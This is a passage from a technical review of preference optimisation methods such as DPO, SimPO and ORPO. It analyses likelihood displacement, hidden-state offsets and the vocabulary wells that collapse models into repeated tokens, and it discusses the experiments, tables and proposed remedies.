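Yuan and colleagues (2024) call this gradient entanglement in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. The change in each answer's log-probability depends on the other answer's gradient through the inner product $g_w \cdot g_l$. When this product is large, the two log-probabilities rise or fall together. Yuan and colleagues find the same effect in margin-based losses generally.

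Suppose the log-probability gradients for the chosen and rejected answers have lengths 3 and 5 and an inner product of 12. The chosen answer's log-probability changes by 9 - 12 = -3 units and the rejected answer's by 12 - 25 = -13, so the gap widens by 10 while both fall. If both gradients had length 3, the inner product could not exceed 9, and the chosen answer's log-probability could not fall. So for the chosen answer to become less likely, the two answers must be similar and the rejected one must have the larger gradient. A larger gradient is more likely when the rejected answer is longer or the model predicts its tokens badly.

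SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length, so the chosen answer gets more weight than the rejected one when it is shorter and less when it is longer. Razin and colleagues show in an extension of their theory that giving the chosen answer more weight helps to keep it probable.

In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured the overlap on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, using a Llama 3 8B model after SFT. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of the pairs, so in most pairs, pushing the rejected answer down also pulls the chosen one down. The chosen answer falls only if this pull outweighs $\|g_w\|^2$, so the share of chosen answers that fall can be smaller than 71.4%. They also found that DPO lowered the average log-probability of the chosen answers on held-out pairs, so the drop isn't confined to the training data.

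Some of the overlap comes from pairs whose answers are identical or nearly identical. Yang and colleagues found one UltraFeedback pair in which both answers are "Female." and another in which both describe, in nearly the same words, Dan getting a coke out of a cooler.

Their method, DPO-Shift, multiplies the rejected answer's term in DPO's loss by a factor below 1. When the inner product is positive, this raises the chosen answer's probability compared with ordinary DPO, but it usually narrows the margin, so they recommend keeping the factor close to 1.

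### One prompt and one token

Several papers had reported both answers becoming less probable before Razin and colleagues named the effect likelihood displacement in 2024. The explanations they proposed were limited model capacity, the number of training examples or tokens, and the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement could occur without any of these factors.

The experiments used prompts from Persona, a dataset that asks whether a model would say a given statement, to train OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B to prefer one single-token reply over another. Each model first had a light round of SFT. Each setting had ten runs, and each run applied 100 steps of DPO to a different prompt. The results include only the runs in which the loss fell at every step, which left five to ten per setting.

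| Model | Trained to prefer | Largest fall in chosen token | Main gain by step 5 | Main gain by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Yes, +0.87 | Yes with a leading space, +0.60 |
| | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, +0.40 | No with a leading space, +0.44 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Yes, +0.88 | Yes, +0.71 |
| | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | No, +0.82 | No, +0.84 |
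| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Yes, +0.53 | yes with a leading space, +0.69 |
| | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Sure, +0.79 | Sure, +0.86 |

The chosen answer's probability falls sharply even in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one-token answers, so the fall does not require any of the causes proposed earlier. This displacement also occurred in models that had skipped SFT. In Llama-3-8B without SFT, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.94 to as low as 0.10.

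However, the column of falls makes the damage look more lasting than it was, because it records the largest drop between any two steps, even if the token's probability had risen beforehand or recovered afterwards. In at least four of the six settings, the chosen token was more probable at the end of training than at the start. OLMo's swing from "No" to "Yes" was also temporary, and by step 25 most of the probability had gone to "no" with a leading space, which means the same as "No". The experiment is good evidence that DPO can briefly favour the opposite of the chosen answer, but weak evidence that the effect lasts.

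The theory behind these results generalises the three-token example. Razin and colleagues proved that, for single-token answers, training pushes down the chosen token's log-probability more strongly when its output vector has a large inner product with the rejected token's. Tokens whose output vectors align with the chosen vector minus the rejected one gain most. In all six settings, most of that difference was perpendicular to the chosen vector, so it could easily point towards a token with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

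### Measuring which pairs cause displacement

Longer answers have a hidden state at every token. For these, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l \rangle - \|S_w\|^2,$$

where $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sums of the hidden states across the chosen and rejected answers. It has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, with hidden states in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability.

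The proof behind the CHES score assumes, as a simplification, that training can adjust each hidden state freely. The exact formula multiplies each inner product by a coefficient that can be negative, but CHES sets all these coefficients to one, although only about 69% were positive in the models and datasets tested.

The score still predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues scored pairs from two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, and selected five groups of 512 pairs, from lowest-scoring to highest. They trained a fresh copy of each model on each group with DPO. On UltraFeedback, the size of the fall in the chosen answers' probability followed the ranking exactly in Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, and the chosen answers in the lowest-scoring group became more probable. OLMo-1B gave similar results on AlpacaFarm. The same test did not support an earlier suggestion that displacement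 comes from pairs in which few edits turn one answer into the other. The similarity of the final hidden states alone also failed to predict displacement.

Part of CHES's success may come from answer length. If the rejected answer has the same average hidden state as the chosen one but is twice as long, $S_l$ is twice $S_w$, and the score is $\|S_w\|^2$, which is high. The high-scoring pairs tended to have longer rejected answers. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered data with a version that compares average hidden states, which gives the pair in this example a score of zero.

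### Squeezing towards tokens the model already favours

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives a different explanation, which Razin and colleagues summarise and dispute. When training pushes a token down, softmax raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains most. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and suggest that it causes displacement.

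For example, a model might give its favourite token a probability of 90%, the chosen token 9% and the rejected token 1%. A gradient step of size 1 against the rejected token alone raises the favourite's score by 0.90 but the chosen token's by only 0.09. The favourite's probability rises to 95.6% and the chosen token's falls to 4.3%, even though the step did not target the chosen token.

But DPO also pushes the chosen token up. Razin and colleagues proved that when the hidden state is fixed and each answer is one token, the two pushes cancel for every other token. In the same example, the chosen token's score rises by 1, the rejected token's falls by 1 and the favourite's doesn't change, so the chosen token's probability rises from 9% to 21%. In this setting, which they say is the one Ren and Sutherland analysed, the chosen token can never become less probable.

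This seems to rule out squeezing as a complete explanation for one-token answers, the only case the proof covers. Squeezing could still operate in longer answers. After two answers diverge, the model predicts their tokens from different preceding text, so the loss pushes down a late token in the rejected answer without pushing up a chosen token in the same context.

The accounts also differ on where the probability goes. Under squeezing, it moves to tokens that were already likely. In Razin and colleagues' theory, a token's change in probability depends on how its output vector lines up with the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors, so even an unlikely token can gain, as the third token did in the example. Gradient entanglement explains why the chosen answer becomes less likely but doesn't by itself identify the answers that replace it. None of the three is a theory of broken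 text, which may also involve a shift in hidden states common to both answers (a common-mode offset).

### When displacement is harmful

Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general chat training, because DPO has improved many models there. They argue that almost any displacement will do harm in mathematics, where a problem has few correct answers, whereas an open-ended request has many acceptable ones. This could help explain why Meng and colleagues' models scored lower on GSM8K, but we can't tell from a lower score which answers gained probability.

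Their test of harmful displacement used SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each generated two answers to every prompt, and another model judged which were refusals. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. Training used 85% of the 435 usable prompts, which gave each model about 370 pairs, enough for roughly a dozen updates.

Using DPO to train Gemma and Llama only to refuse made them refuse less often. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on the test prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, the chosen and rejected answers were both refusals, so DPO was making one refusal less likely in order to favour a similar one. In one of Llama's pairs, both answers declined to write an email promoting a pyramid scheme, but Llama wrote the email after DPO.

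Razin and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first added an SFT term to DPO's loss. The second kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The third used answers written by a range of other models, always pairing a refusal with an answer that complied. All three avoided the drop in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did. The changes in the chosen answers' log-probabilities are less intuitive:

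| Training | Gemma-2B-IT (nats) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | -59.2 | -48.1 |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | -45.7 | -27.7 |
| DPO on refusal-versus-compliance pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

The filtered models refused more often even though their chosen answers still became much less probable. Filtering apparently made this displacement harmless without stopping it, presumably because the probability moved to other refusals. The chosen answer's log-probability is therefore a poor guide to whether training has damaged a model, and researchers also need to look at what the model writes instead.

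The filter comparison kept only about 18 pairs (5% of 370) and had no randomly selected set of the same size to compare against. Fewer pairs mean less training, which could explain a smaller drop in refusals, but not easily a rise. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked as well, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. The refusal-versus-compliance runs also do not isolate the effect of how distinct the answers are, because they used different authors and a learning rate one-fifth as high.

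The filter discards nearly all the data, but Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *ComPO* that pairs with similar answers still contain useful information. They use DPO for the clearer pairs and a different procedure for the rest, which tries small random changes to the model's weights, checks which ones make the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, and combines the results into an update. A change that lowers the probability of both answers fails the check, even if it widens the margin. They report that this works on Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B models.

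Chen and colleagues present their work as complementing the CHES filter, which compares the two answers' hidden states, but they sort pairs by how similar the answers' likelihoods are. Two answers can be equally likely without having similar hidden states, so the two methods may pick out different pairs. They also mistakenly say that the filter removes pairs with low CHES scores, when it removes pairs with high ones.

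### What ORPO's supervised term does

ORPO's SFT term penalises any fall in the chosen answer's probability. In the three-token example with $\lambda = 0.1$, moving the hidden state to (1, 2) therefore raises ORPO's loss from 0.93 to 1.22, whereas the same move lowers DPO's and SimPO's losses.

This protection depends on $\lambda$, the weight on the ranking part of the loss. When $\lambda$ is above about 0.84, the same move would lower ORPO's loss too. Hong and colleagues used values well below this threshold, but the range Meng and colleagues searched extends above it.

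The effect on a training step is similar. Razin and colleagues proved that adding an SFT term to a loss like DPO's always pushes the chosen answer up by an extra amount proportional to $\|g_w\|^2$. In the earlier example with gradients of lengths 3 and 5, the ranking part lowered the chosen answer by 3 units, and an equally weighted SFT term would raise it by 9, so a third of that weight is enough to stop the fall. Razin and colleagues did not test ORPO, and its odds ratio weights the two gradients somewhat differently, but with $\lambda$ at 0.1 its SFT term should usually outweigh the ranking part.

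The SFT term does not control where the rejected answer's lost probability goes. Suppose the chosen token in the three-token example stays at 42%, the rejected one falls to 19% and the third rises from 16% to 39%. The SFT term is unchanged, the ranking term improves, and ORPO's total loss falls from 0.93 to 0.89. The loss would fall further if the chosen token gained that probability instead, but it does not directly penalise the third token's gain.

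In longer answers, the SFT term also trains the model only to predict each token of the chosen text given the chosen tokens before it. It does not directly control what the model writes after departing from that text, or how the model answers other prompts. In *ECHO*, adding an SFT term did not stop one Llama-2 run from developing a vocabulary well.

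## How does lost probability turn into broken text, and why only in some models?

Text breaks down when the lost probability goes to the same unsuitable token at almost every position. In an October 2026 preprint, Li and colleagues trace the breakdown to what they call the common-mode offset, a shift in the model's final hidden states that is nearly the same for every prompt, every position and both answers in a pair.

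Razin and colleagues used the similarity of two answers' hidden states to predict how far the chosen answer's probability would fall. Li and colleagues later measured how training moves the hidden states, which also makes it possible to predict which token gains the probability.

### A shift that both answers share

Li and colleagues ran the same text through a model before and after preference training and compared the final hidden states at each position $t$. They averaged the differences over all positions of a rejected answer, and then over a set of such answers, usually 80. This average is the common-mode offset $\bar b$, and whatever remains at a given position is the residual $r_t$:

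$$h_t - h_t^{\text{base}} = \bar b + r_t.$$

The offset is an average of many shifts, so it is meaningful only if the individual shifts resemble it. In six runs, a separate offset was computed for each of 900 rejected answers. The median cosine between these offsets and their average was above 0.97, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The offsets for chosen and rejected answers also pointed in similar directions, with cosines from 0.83 to 0.996.

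To find out what the offset does by itself, they added it to the original model's hidden states and recomputed the log-probabilities of held-out answers.

| Run that produced the offset | Chosen answers (nats per token) | Rejected answers (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, driving lists, collapsed | -65.1 | -65.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback, collapsed | -14.5 | -15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback, collapsed | -26.0 | -27.1 |
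| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback, collapsed | -29.2 | -30.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback, SimPO | -0.23 | -0.26 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback, DPO | -0.005 | -0.013 |

In the four collapsed runs, both answers become far less probable, but the average gap between their log-probabilities changes by at most about 1 nat, so a ranking loss barely changes. Both answers fall together because a token whose score rises far above the others also raises $\log Z$, which lowers every other token's log-probability by roughly the same amount. Random shifts of the same length as the offset changed the log-probabilities by only 0.3 to 2.2 nats on average, so the damage depends mainly on the offset's direction.

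The SimPO and DPO rows suggest that the offset is not the main cause of ordinary likelihood displacement. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and found a different pattern, in which most tokens changed by less than 2.5 nats but the worst-hit token in an answer typically lost about 10. They conclude that a few outlier tokens account for much of the displacement.

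Why the offset grows is harder to explain than why the loss does not stop it. Li and colleagues' explanation is that all positions and both answers share the same parameters, so an update meant for one answer also moves the hidden states of the other. They also trained Llama-2-7B on the driving data by imitation, without a ranking loss. This too produced an offset shared by chosen and rejected answers (cosine 0.99), but it raised no token's score by more than 3.4 nats. So fine-tuning seems to create the offset, and the ranking loss seems to turn it towards a particular token, though how it does so is unclear. They prove that a ranking loss constrains a shared shift along only one direction, but the proof is an approximation for small shifts, and the shifts in collapsed models are large.

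Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found a similar shift that was useful. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, they used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. Its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, with little loss of fluency. The weights barely changed, and the parts of the network that promote toxic words were still there, but the small changes added up to an offset that kept the hidden states away from the regions where those parts become active.

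*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking. Fine-tuning had consistently shifted the models' middle-layer activations, even on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. Adding this shift back while the models generated text made the output resemble the fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the effect. This suggests that a narrow dataset like the driving lists may encourage a large offset, although none of the fine-tuning was preference training.

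### From the shift to one repeated token

Each token's score is a dot product with the hidden state, so adding $\bar b$ changes that score by the same amount at every position, much as the shift in the three-token example lifted the third token.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) independently support this step in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They used reinforcement learning to train a single vector added to a model's last layer. The vector biased the model towards particular words, mostly at the start of an answer, where it favoured "To" and "Step".

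Whether a token takes over depends on how far behind it started. Li and colleagues define three quantities for a candidate token at position $t$:

- The base gap $m_t$ is the distance between the token's score and the score of the original model's favourite token.
- The gain $g_t$ is the amount by which the offset raises the token relative to that favourite.
- The dose is the gain divided by the gap, $D_t = g_t/m_t$.

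Suppose the base gap is 20 nats, which makes the candidate about 485 million times less probable than the favourite. A gain of 10 nats gives a dose of 0.5 and leaves the candidate 10 nats behind. It is still about 22,000 times less probable, so the model will almost never write it. A gain of 25 nats gives a dose of 1.25 and puts the candidate 5 nats ahead. It is then about 148 times as probable as the old favourite, so the model writes it nearly every time.

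The offset is still there at the next position, so the same token gets the same boost. If the gap there is also smaller than the gain, the model repeats the token.

Because probability depends exponentially on score, the takeover can be quick. In seven of nine models that Li and colleagues checked every 50 steps, the vocabulary well went from leading at under 10% of positions in the rejected answers to leading at more than half within 100 steps. In all nine, the median dose had already passed 1 when the well took over, ranging from 1.1 to 4.1.

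If the offset acts alone, a threshold of one follows from the definition of the dose. Trained models also have a residual, which could in principle lift a token by itself. Li and colleagues therefore checked 510 training snapshots and found none in which the well led at most of the rejected positions while the median dose was below one. In these runs, a dose above one was necessary for the well to lead this widely, but not always enough.

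This differs from the squeezing effect, in which probability moves to tokens the model already favours. The tokens that became wells typically started 17 to 39 nats behind the favourite, so squeezing would have given them almost no probability. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) links squeezing to repetitive text after off-policy DPO. The two explanations could apply to different cases, or squeezing could speed up a takeover once the offset has lifted a token to the top, but the ECHO experiments do not test that combination.

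### Seventeen models, one training recipe

Li and colleagues trained 17 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the same 5,383 driving prompts. They describe all 17 as base models, although one is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each prompt came with four answers ranked by the severity of their physical consequences. The loss compares the best answer with the other three, then the second-best with the remaining two, and then the last two with each other, so the worst answer is on the losing side three times. In the main Llama-2 run, the more often an answer was on the losing side, the further its probability fell.

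The basic training budget was 504 updates, or three passes through the data. Some models received three or six times as much training. The table shows each model at the smallest tested budget at which it collapsed, or at the largest tested budget if it never collapsed.

| Model | Budget | Lost probability taken by top token | Repetitive or nearly empty samples | Token or word that took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
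| Llama-2-7B | 1× | 89% | 96% | "textt" |
| LLaMA-1-7B | 1× | 53% | 86% | a single token |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1× | 95% | 100% | a run of slashes and asterisks |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1× | 88% | 18% | ".scalablytyped" |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1× | 89% | 61% | a single token |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1× | 13% | 0% | forms of "crash" |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3× | 94% | 99% | a fragment of East Asian text |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3× | 27% | 80% | forms of "collision" |
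| OLMo-3-7B | 3× | 94% | 96% | a quotation mark and four line breaks |
| OLMo-2-7B | 6× | 90% | 21% | "contador" |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6× | 94% | 8% | a single token |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6× | 94% | 100% | a single token |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6× | 90% | 91% | a single token |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 6× | 99% | 100% | a single token |
| Llama-3.2-3B | no collapse at 6× | 44% | 11% | none |
| Phi-3-mini | no collapse at 3× | 18% | 16% | none, though 39% of samples repeat "speed" |
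| Gemma-2-2B | no collapse at 3× | 0.4% | 5% | none |

Of the 17 models, 14 collapsed within 18 passes, which is six times the basic budget. Only six of them collapsed within three passes, which is already more training than the single epoch Meng and colleagues used for SimPO. Llama-3.2-3B is the only model known to have completed 18 passes without collapsing, because Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B were never trained for that long.

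A vocabulary well alone counts as collapse, so the 14 include Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, even though at most 22% of each model's samples were repetitive, nearly empty or stuck on one word. These figures may be too low, because a well can also produce text that keeps changing, such as an endless file path, which repetition counts miss. None of Gemma-2-9B's samples counted as repetitive, yet 11 of the 12 that Li and colleagues saved cycled through forms of "crash".

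Gemma-2-9B's chosen answers had even become slightly more probable, by 0.62 nats per token. So text can break down without any likelihood displacement.

The survey does not show how often SimPO or ORPO would break these models. The loss it uses lacks SimPO's target margin and sets $\beta$ to 0.12 for most prompts, far below the range recommended for SimPO. In separate runs, SimPO itself collapsed two Llama base models, but only after three times the basic amount of training. Li and colleagues did not test ORPO.

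### What separates the models?

Model size does not explain the results. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B both collapsed at the basic budget, while Llama-3.2-3B, which is between them in size and has the same vocabulary size, survived six times that budget. The budgets in the table are also widely spaced. Li and colleagues trained TinyLlama and the three smallest Qwen models only at one and six times the basic budget, so those models could have collapsed at any budget in between.

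Li and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the output vectors. If two tokens' output vectors point in the same direction, the offset gives a larger boost to the token with the longer vector. In 13 of the models, the longest output vector belongs to a rare token. In the LoRA runs on driving data, most of the single-token wells had output vectors among the longest 1% in their model. Most of these wells also never appeared in the training text or in WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million tokens.

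Land and Bartolo (2024) explain where such tokens come from in *Fishing for Magikarp*. Developers usually build a model's vocabulary separately from the model, often from different text, so it can contain tokens that rarely or never appear in the model's training data. Land and Bartolo looked for tokens that seemed under-trained and prompted each model to repeat them. They counted a token as under-trained if the model still gave it a probability below 1%. They confirmed 20 in Llama-2-7B, 53 in Mistral-7B-v0.3, 556 in Llama-3-8B and 3,161 in the first-generation Gemma 2B.

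The number of rare tokens seems to matter little, since Llama-2-7B has very few and collapsed early. One suitable token may be enough. Land and Bartolo also expect the output vectors of under-trained tokens to share a direction, because pretraining lowers all these tokens' scores in the same way. They suggest that models learn a constant part of the hidden state that keeps the scores very low. An offset that weakened this part would raise all the scores at once, which might explain why rare tokens are so easily affected. Nobody appears to have tested this idea on collapsed models.

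A model can also collapse onto an ordinary token. Llama-2-7B collapsed onto "textt" after training on the driving lists, but onto the ordinary token "Conf" after training on UltraFeedback. When Li and colleagues trained all its weights on UltraFeedback, it collapsed onto the space character. The output vectors may make some tokens' probabilities easier to raise, but the training data and method also affect which token the model collapses onto.

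In Llama-3.2-3B, the longest output vectors belong to common word fragments, a difference that Li and colleagues point to. The median dose for the fragment "e" reached 2.75, well above the threshold, but the trained model put "e" first at only 29% of positions in the rejected answers, compared with 80% for the well in Llama-3.1 and 83% in Llama-2. Its samples stayed nearly as fluent as the original model's, even though the rejected answers had lost more than 30 nats per token. Something in the residual must have suppressed the fragment, and Li and colleagues do not explain why this happened in Llama-3.2-3B but not in the others.

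The explanation therefore relies heavily on one exception. Researchers could test it directly by shortening the rare tokens' output vectors in a model that collapses, or lengthening some in Llama-3.2-3B, and then repeating the training.

Some of the variation between models may reflect how strongly the same settings affected each one. The default LoRA learning rate was the same for the smallest and largest models, although small models often need higher rates. When Li and colleagues trained all of Llama-2's weights, the timing of collapse tracked the sum of the learning rate over all steps. From two earlier runs, they predicted that a third would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it collapsed at step 250. A model that survives a given number of updates may still collapse after more updates or larger ones.

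### Four tests of whether the offset causes collapse

An offset that appears in collapsed models could be a side effect rather than a cause. Li and colleagues tried to determine which it was by keeping, adding, subtracting and hiding the offset.

**Keeping only the offset.** They added either the offset or the residual from a collapsed model to the original model's hidden states. With the offset alone, the well became the top token at nearly every position of the rejected answers, even more often than in the fully trained model. The residual alone rarely had this effect, and it seems to work partly against the well. In the driving run, the offset alone would have lowered the log-probability of the chosen answers by 65 nats per token, but full training lowered it by only 21.

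Training all the weights, including the output vectors, gave a similar result. The offset alone put the well first at 98–100% of positions, while the changed output vectors alone did so at no more than 1.5%.

Li and colleagues then added the offset at every position while the original model generated text. The well dominated the output on every held-out prompt. Half the offset was enough to put the well on top, but a quarter was not. Random shifts of the same length produced no well.

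Removing the part of the offset that pointed along the well token's output vector eliminated that well, but the model collapsed onto another token. The problem therefore lies in the offset's overall direction, so banning one bad token would not fix it.

The team subtracted the offset's contribution from the collapsed Llama-2 model's token scores while the model answered 60 held-out prompts.

| Subtracted from the token scores | Degenerate samples | Chosen answers (nats per token) |
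|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | -13.4 |
| The well token's boost only | 22% | -8.7 |
| The eight largest boosts | 65% | -7.2 |
| Half of the whole offset | 0% | -4.7 |
| The whole offset | 7% | -5.3 |

Subtracting half the offset ended the repetition without retraining. The model could continue text normally again, so it had kept its ability to write. It still did not use the required answer format, which it had never learned from the ranking loss. Unexpectedly, removing the eight largest boosts worked worse than removing only the well's boost, which should be among the eight. Li and colleagues do not explain this.

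The other three tests use a model that has already finished training. To test whether the offset matters during training, Li and colleagues subtracted the current offset from the rejected answers' hidden states before computing the ranking loss, which they call centering. An offset that points towards one token normally lowers the rejected answers' scores, and centering stops the offset from affecting those scores. In the main Llama-2 setting, the offset kept most of its length but turned away from individual tokens, and a well did not form.

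This is good evidence that the ranking loss steers the offset, but "hiding" describes the method only loosely. The correction applies to the rejected side, so an offset that damages the chosen answer no longer cancels out in the comparison. The loss may have started to penalise the well instead of being unaffected by it.

The tests are strong evidence that the offset produces the well in these runs. Injecting the offset into a healthy model can create a well, and the subtraction test shows that a collapsed model depends on the offset. The evidence about what happens during training is narrower, because the clearest result from hiding the offset comes from one setting.

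Li and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that collapse comes from token scores growing too large overall. They added a penalty that reduced $\log Z$ by a factor of 2.5. The well still received 65–66% of the lost probability, compared with 74% without the penalty. They treat this as supporting evidence only, because it is hard to measure how much the penalty affected training.

Li and colleagues repeated the two main Llama-2 settings with two more seeds each, and the same tokens dominated the output every time. Almost all their other results, including most of the 17-model survey, come from single runs. No other group appears to have published a replication or criticism yet. Li and colleagues plan to release the code and driving data when the paper is formally published.

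### Preventing the well during training

Li and colleagues turned these results into a training recipe. It combines centering with one or both of two penalties. The norm penalty keeps the offset short. The loudness penalty lets the offset grow but discourages it from favouring any single token:

$$\lambda_{\text{loud}}\,\kappa \log \sum_v \exp\!\left(\frac{(W\bar b)_v}{\kappa}\right).$$

Here $W$ is the output matrix and $(W\bar b)_v$ is the boost that the offset gives token $v$. $\lambda_{\text{loud}}$ sets the penalty's strength. The rest of the expression is a smooth version of the largest boost, and $\kappa$ controls how smooth it is. On the driving lists, the recipe adds an SFT term on the chosen answer, with a weight of 1.

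They compared it with three methods that control the answers' probabilities directly. One used the same SFT term alone. DPO-Positive penalises the model when the chosen answer becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. N-DPO, which Im and colleagues proposed, tries to preserve the total probability of the two answers:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{P_\theta(y_w \mid x)+P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)+P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2,$$

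where $P$ is the typical token probability that ORPO also uses. If the chosen and rejected answers start at 0.30 and 0.37, the total is 0.67. The penalty is zero if they move to 0.40 and 0.27. It is also zero if they move to 0.67 and almost nothing. Like ORPO's SFT term, the penalty does not control which tokens replace those of the rejected answer.

| Method | Model | Budget | Lost probability taken by top token | Degenerate samples | Held-out pairs ranked correctly |
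|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, loudness penalty | Llama-2-7B | 3× | 20% | 6–12% | 95% |
| Recipe, both penalties | Mistral-7B | 1× | 15% | 3% | 94% |
| Recipe, both penalties | Qwen2.5-7B | 3× | 8% | 2% | 96% |
| Recipe, both penalties | Llama-3.1-8B | 3× | 13% | 7% | 96% |
| SFT term only | Llama-2-7B | 3× | 71% | 2% | 97% |
| N-DPO | Llama-2-7B | 3× | 78% | 18% | 96% |
| DPO-Positive | Llama-2-7B | 3× | 81% | 24% | 96% |

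The recipe prevented a well in all four models, and an ordinary token such as the full stop gained the most probability. The three alternatives each left most of the lost probability on one rare token. But the SFT term alone produced fewer degenerate samples on Llama-2 than the recipe did. Li and colleagues explain that a well can sit after the end of the desired answer, where the SFT term has no effect and which a test of normal length doesn't reach. Such a model is at risk if it keeps writing past the answer, but its visible answers are mostly fine.

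The comparison is also not a fair test of N-DPO as a complete method, because Li and colleagues attached it to their list-ranking loss and trained a base model for nine passes. Im and colleagues, who designed it for DPO and SimPO, report that it raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval 2 scores by more than 20% and its general benchmark scores by more than 9%, both in relative terms.

Preventing a well does not by itself make the answers good. Li and colleagues tried the recipe on Llama-2-7B with UltraFeedback and used a reward model to compare its answers with the original model's. With an SFT term of weight 1, the recipe won on 65% of prompts, but the SFT term without any offset control won on 64%. Centering and the loudness penalty without an SFT term won on only 17%. On this dataset, nearly all the improvement in the text came from the SFT term.

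The recipe also has limits under longer training. At six times the budget, with both penalties, about half of the lost probability in the two OLMo models went to punctuation and to tokens that end the text too early. The residual, rather than the offset, was now lifting the remaining wells. Li and colleagues added a third penalty on the residual, which solved the problem on OLMo-3-7B. On OLMo-2-7B, the probability moved again, into loops of related words and tokens that the original model had assigned very low probability.

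## Do the loss settings or the missing reference model cause collapse?

Loss settings can determine whether a model collapses. The lack of a reference model seems to matter much less in offline training. When Li and colleagues added a reference model to a loss that makes Llama-2-7B collapse, Llama-2-7B still collapsed.

### How far a loss keeps pushing

DPO and SimPO push hardest on pairs that the model ranks wrongly and push less as the chosen answer's lead grows. The push never reaches zero, so Li and colleagues set a cut-off where the quantity inside $\sigma$ is 5 and the push is about 1% as strong as it was at 0. The demand of a loss is the lead per token that the chosen answer needs to reach this cut-off. It equals $(5+\gamma)/\beta$ for losses that average log-probabilities over tokens, and $5/(\beta|y|)$ for DPO, which sums them.

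| Loss | Settings | Calculation | Demand (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β = 0.1, 182-token answers | 5 / (0.1 × 182) | 0.3 |
| SimPO | β = 2.5, γ = 1 | (5 + 1) / 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Per-token ranking | β = 0.12 | 5 / 0.12 | 42 |

DPO requires the probability of a typical chosen token, relative to that of a typical rejected one, to rise by only about 30% from its value at the start of training. SimPO requires the chosen token to be 11 times as probable as the rejected one, and per-token ranking requires it to be about 10¹⁸ times as probable.

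Per-token ranking is SimPO without the target margin. Its $\beta$ is so small that pairs the model has learned and pairs it hasn't get similar weights. If the chosen answer already leads by 3 nats per token, SimPO gives the pair a weight of 0.0015, compared with 0.73 for a tie. Per-token ranking gives it 0.41, compared with 0.50 for a tie, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart almost as strongly as when they were tied.

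### The same pairs under different losses

Li and colleagues compared these losses on about 15,700 UltraFeedback pairs. Three passes through these pairs use about as many examples as three-quarters of an epoch on SimPO's usual training data. A reward model then compared each trained model's answers with the base model's. As before, a well needs a dose above one, which means the offset's boost to a token is larger than the gap the token has to close.

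| Loss and base model | Passes | Dose | Degenerate samples | Preferred to base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, Llama-2-7B | 3 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model, Llama-2-7B | 3 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| | 9 | 4.53 | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO, Llama-2-7B, LoRA | 3 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| | 9 | 0.53 | 28% | 6% |
| SimPO, Llama-2-7B, all parameters | 3 | 0.33 | 0.7% | 10% |
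| | 9 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, Llama-3.1-8B, all parameters | 3 | 0.52 | 30% | 13% |
| | 9 | 1.30 | 86% | 3% |
| DPO, Llama-2-7B, LoRA | 3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| | 9 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

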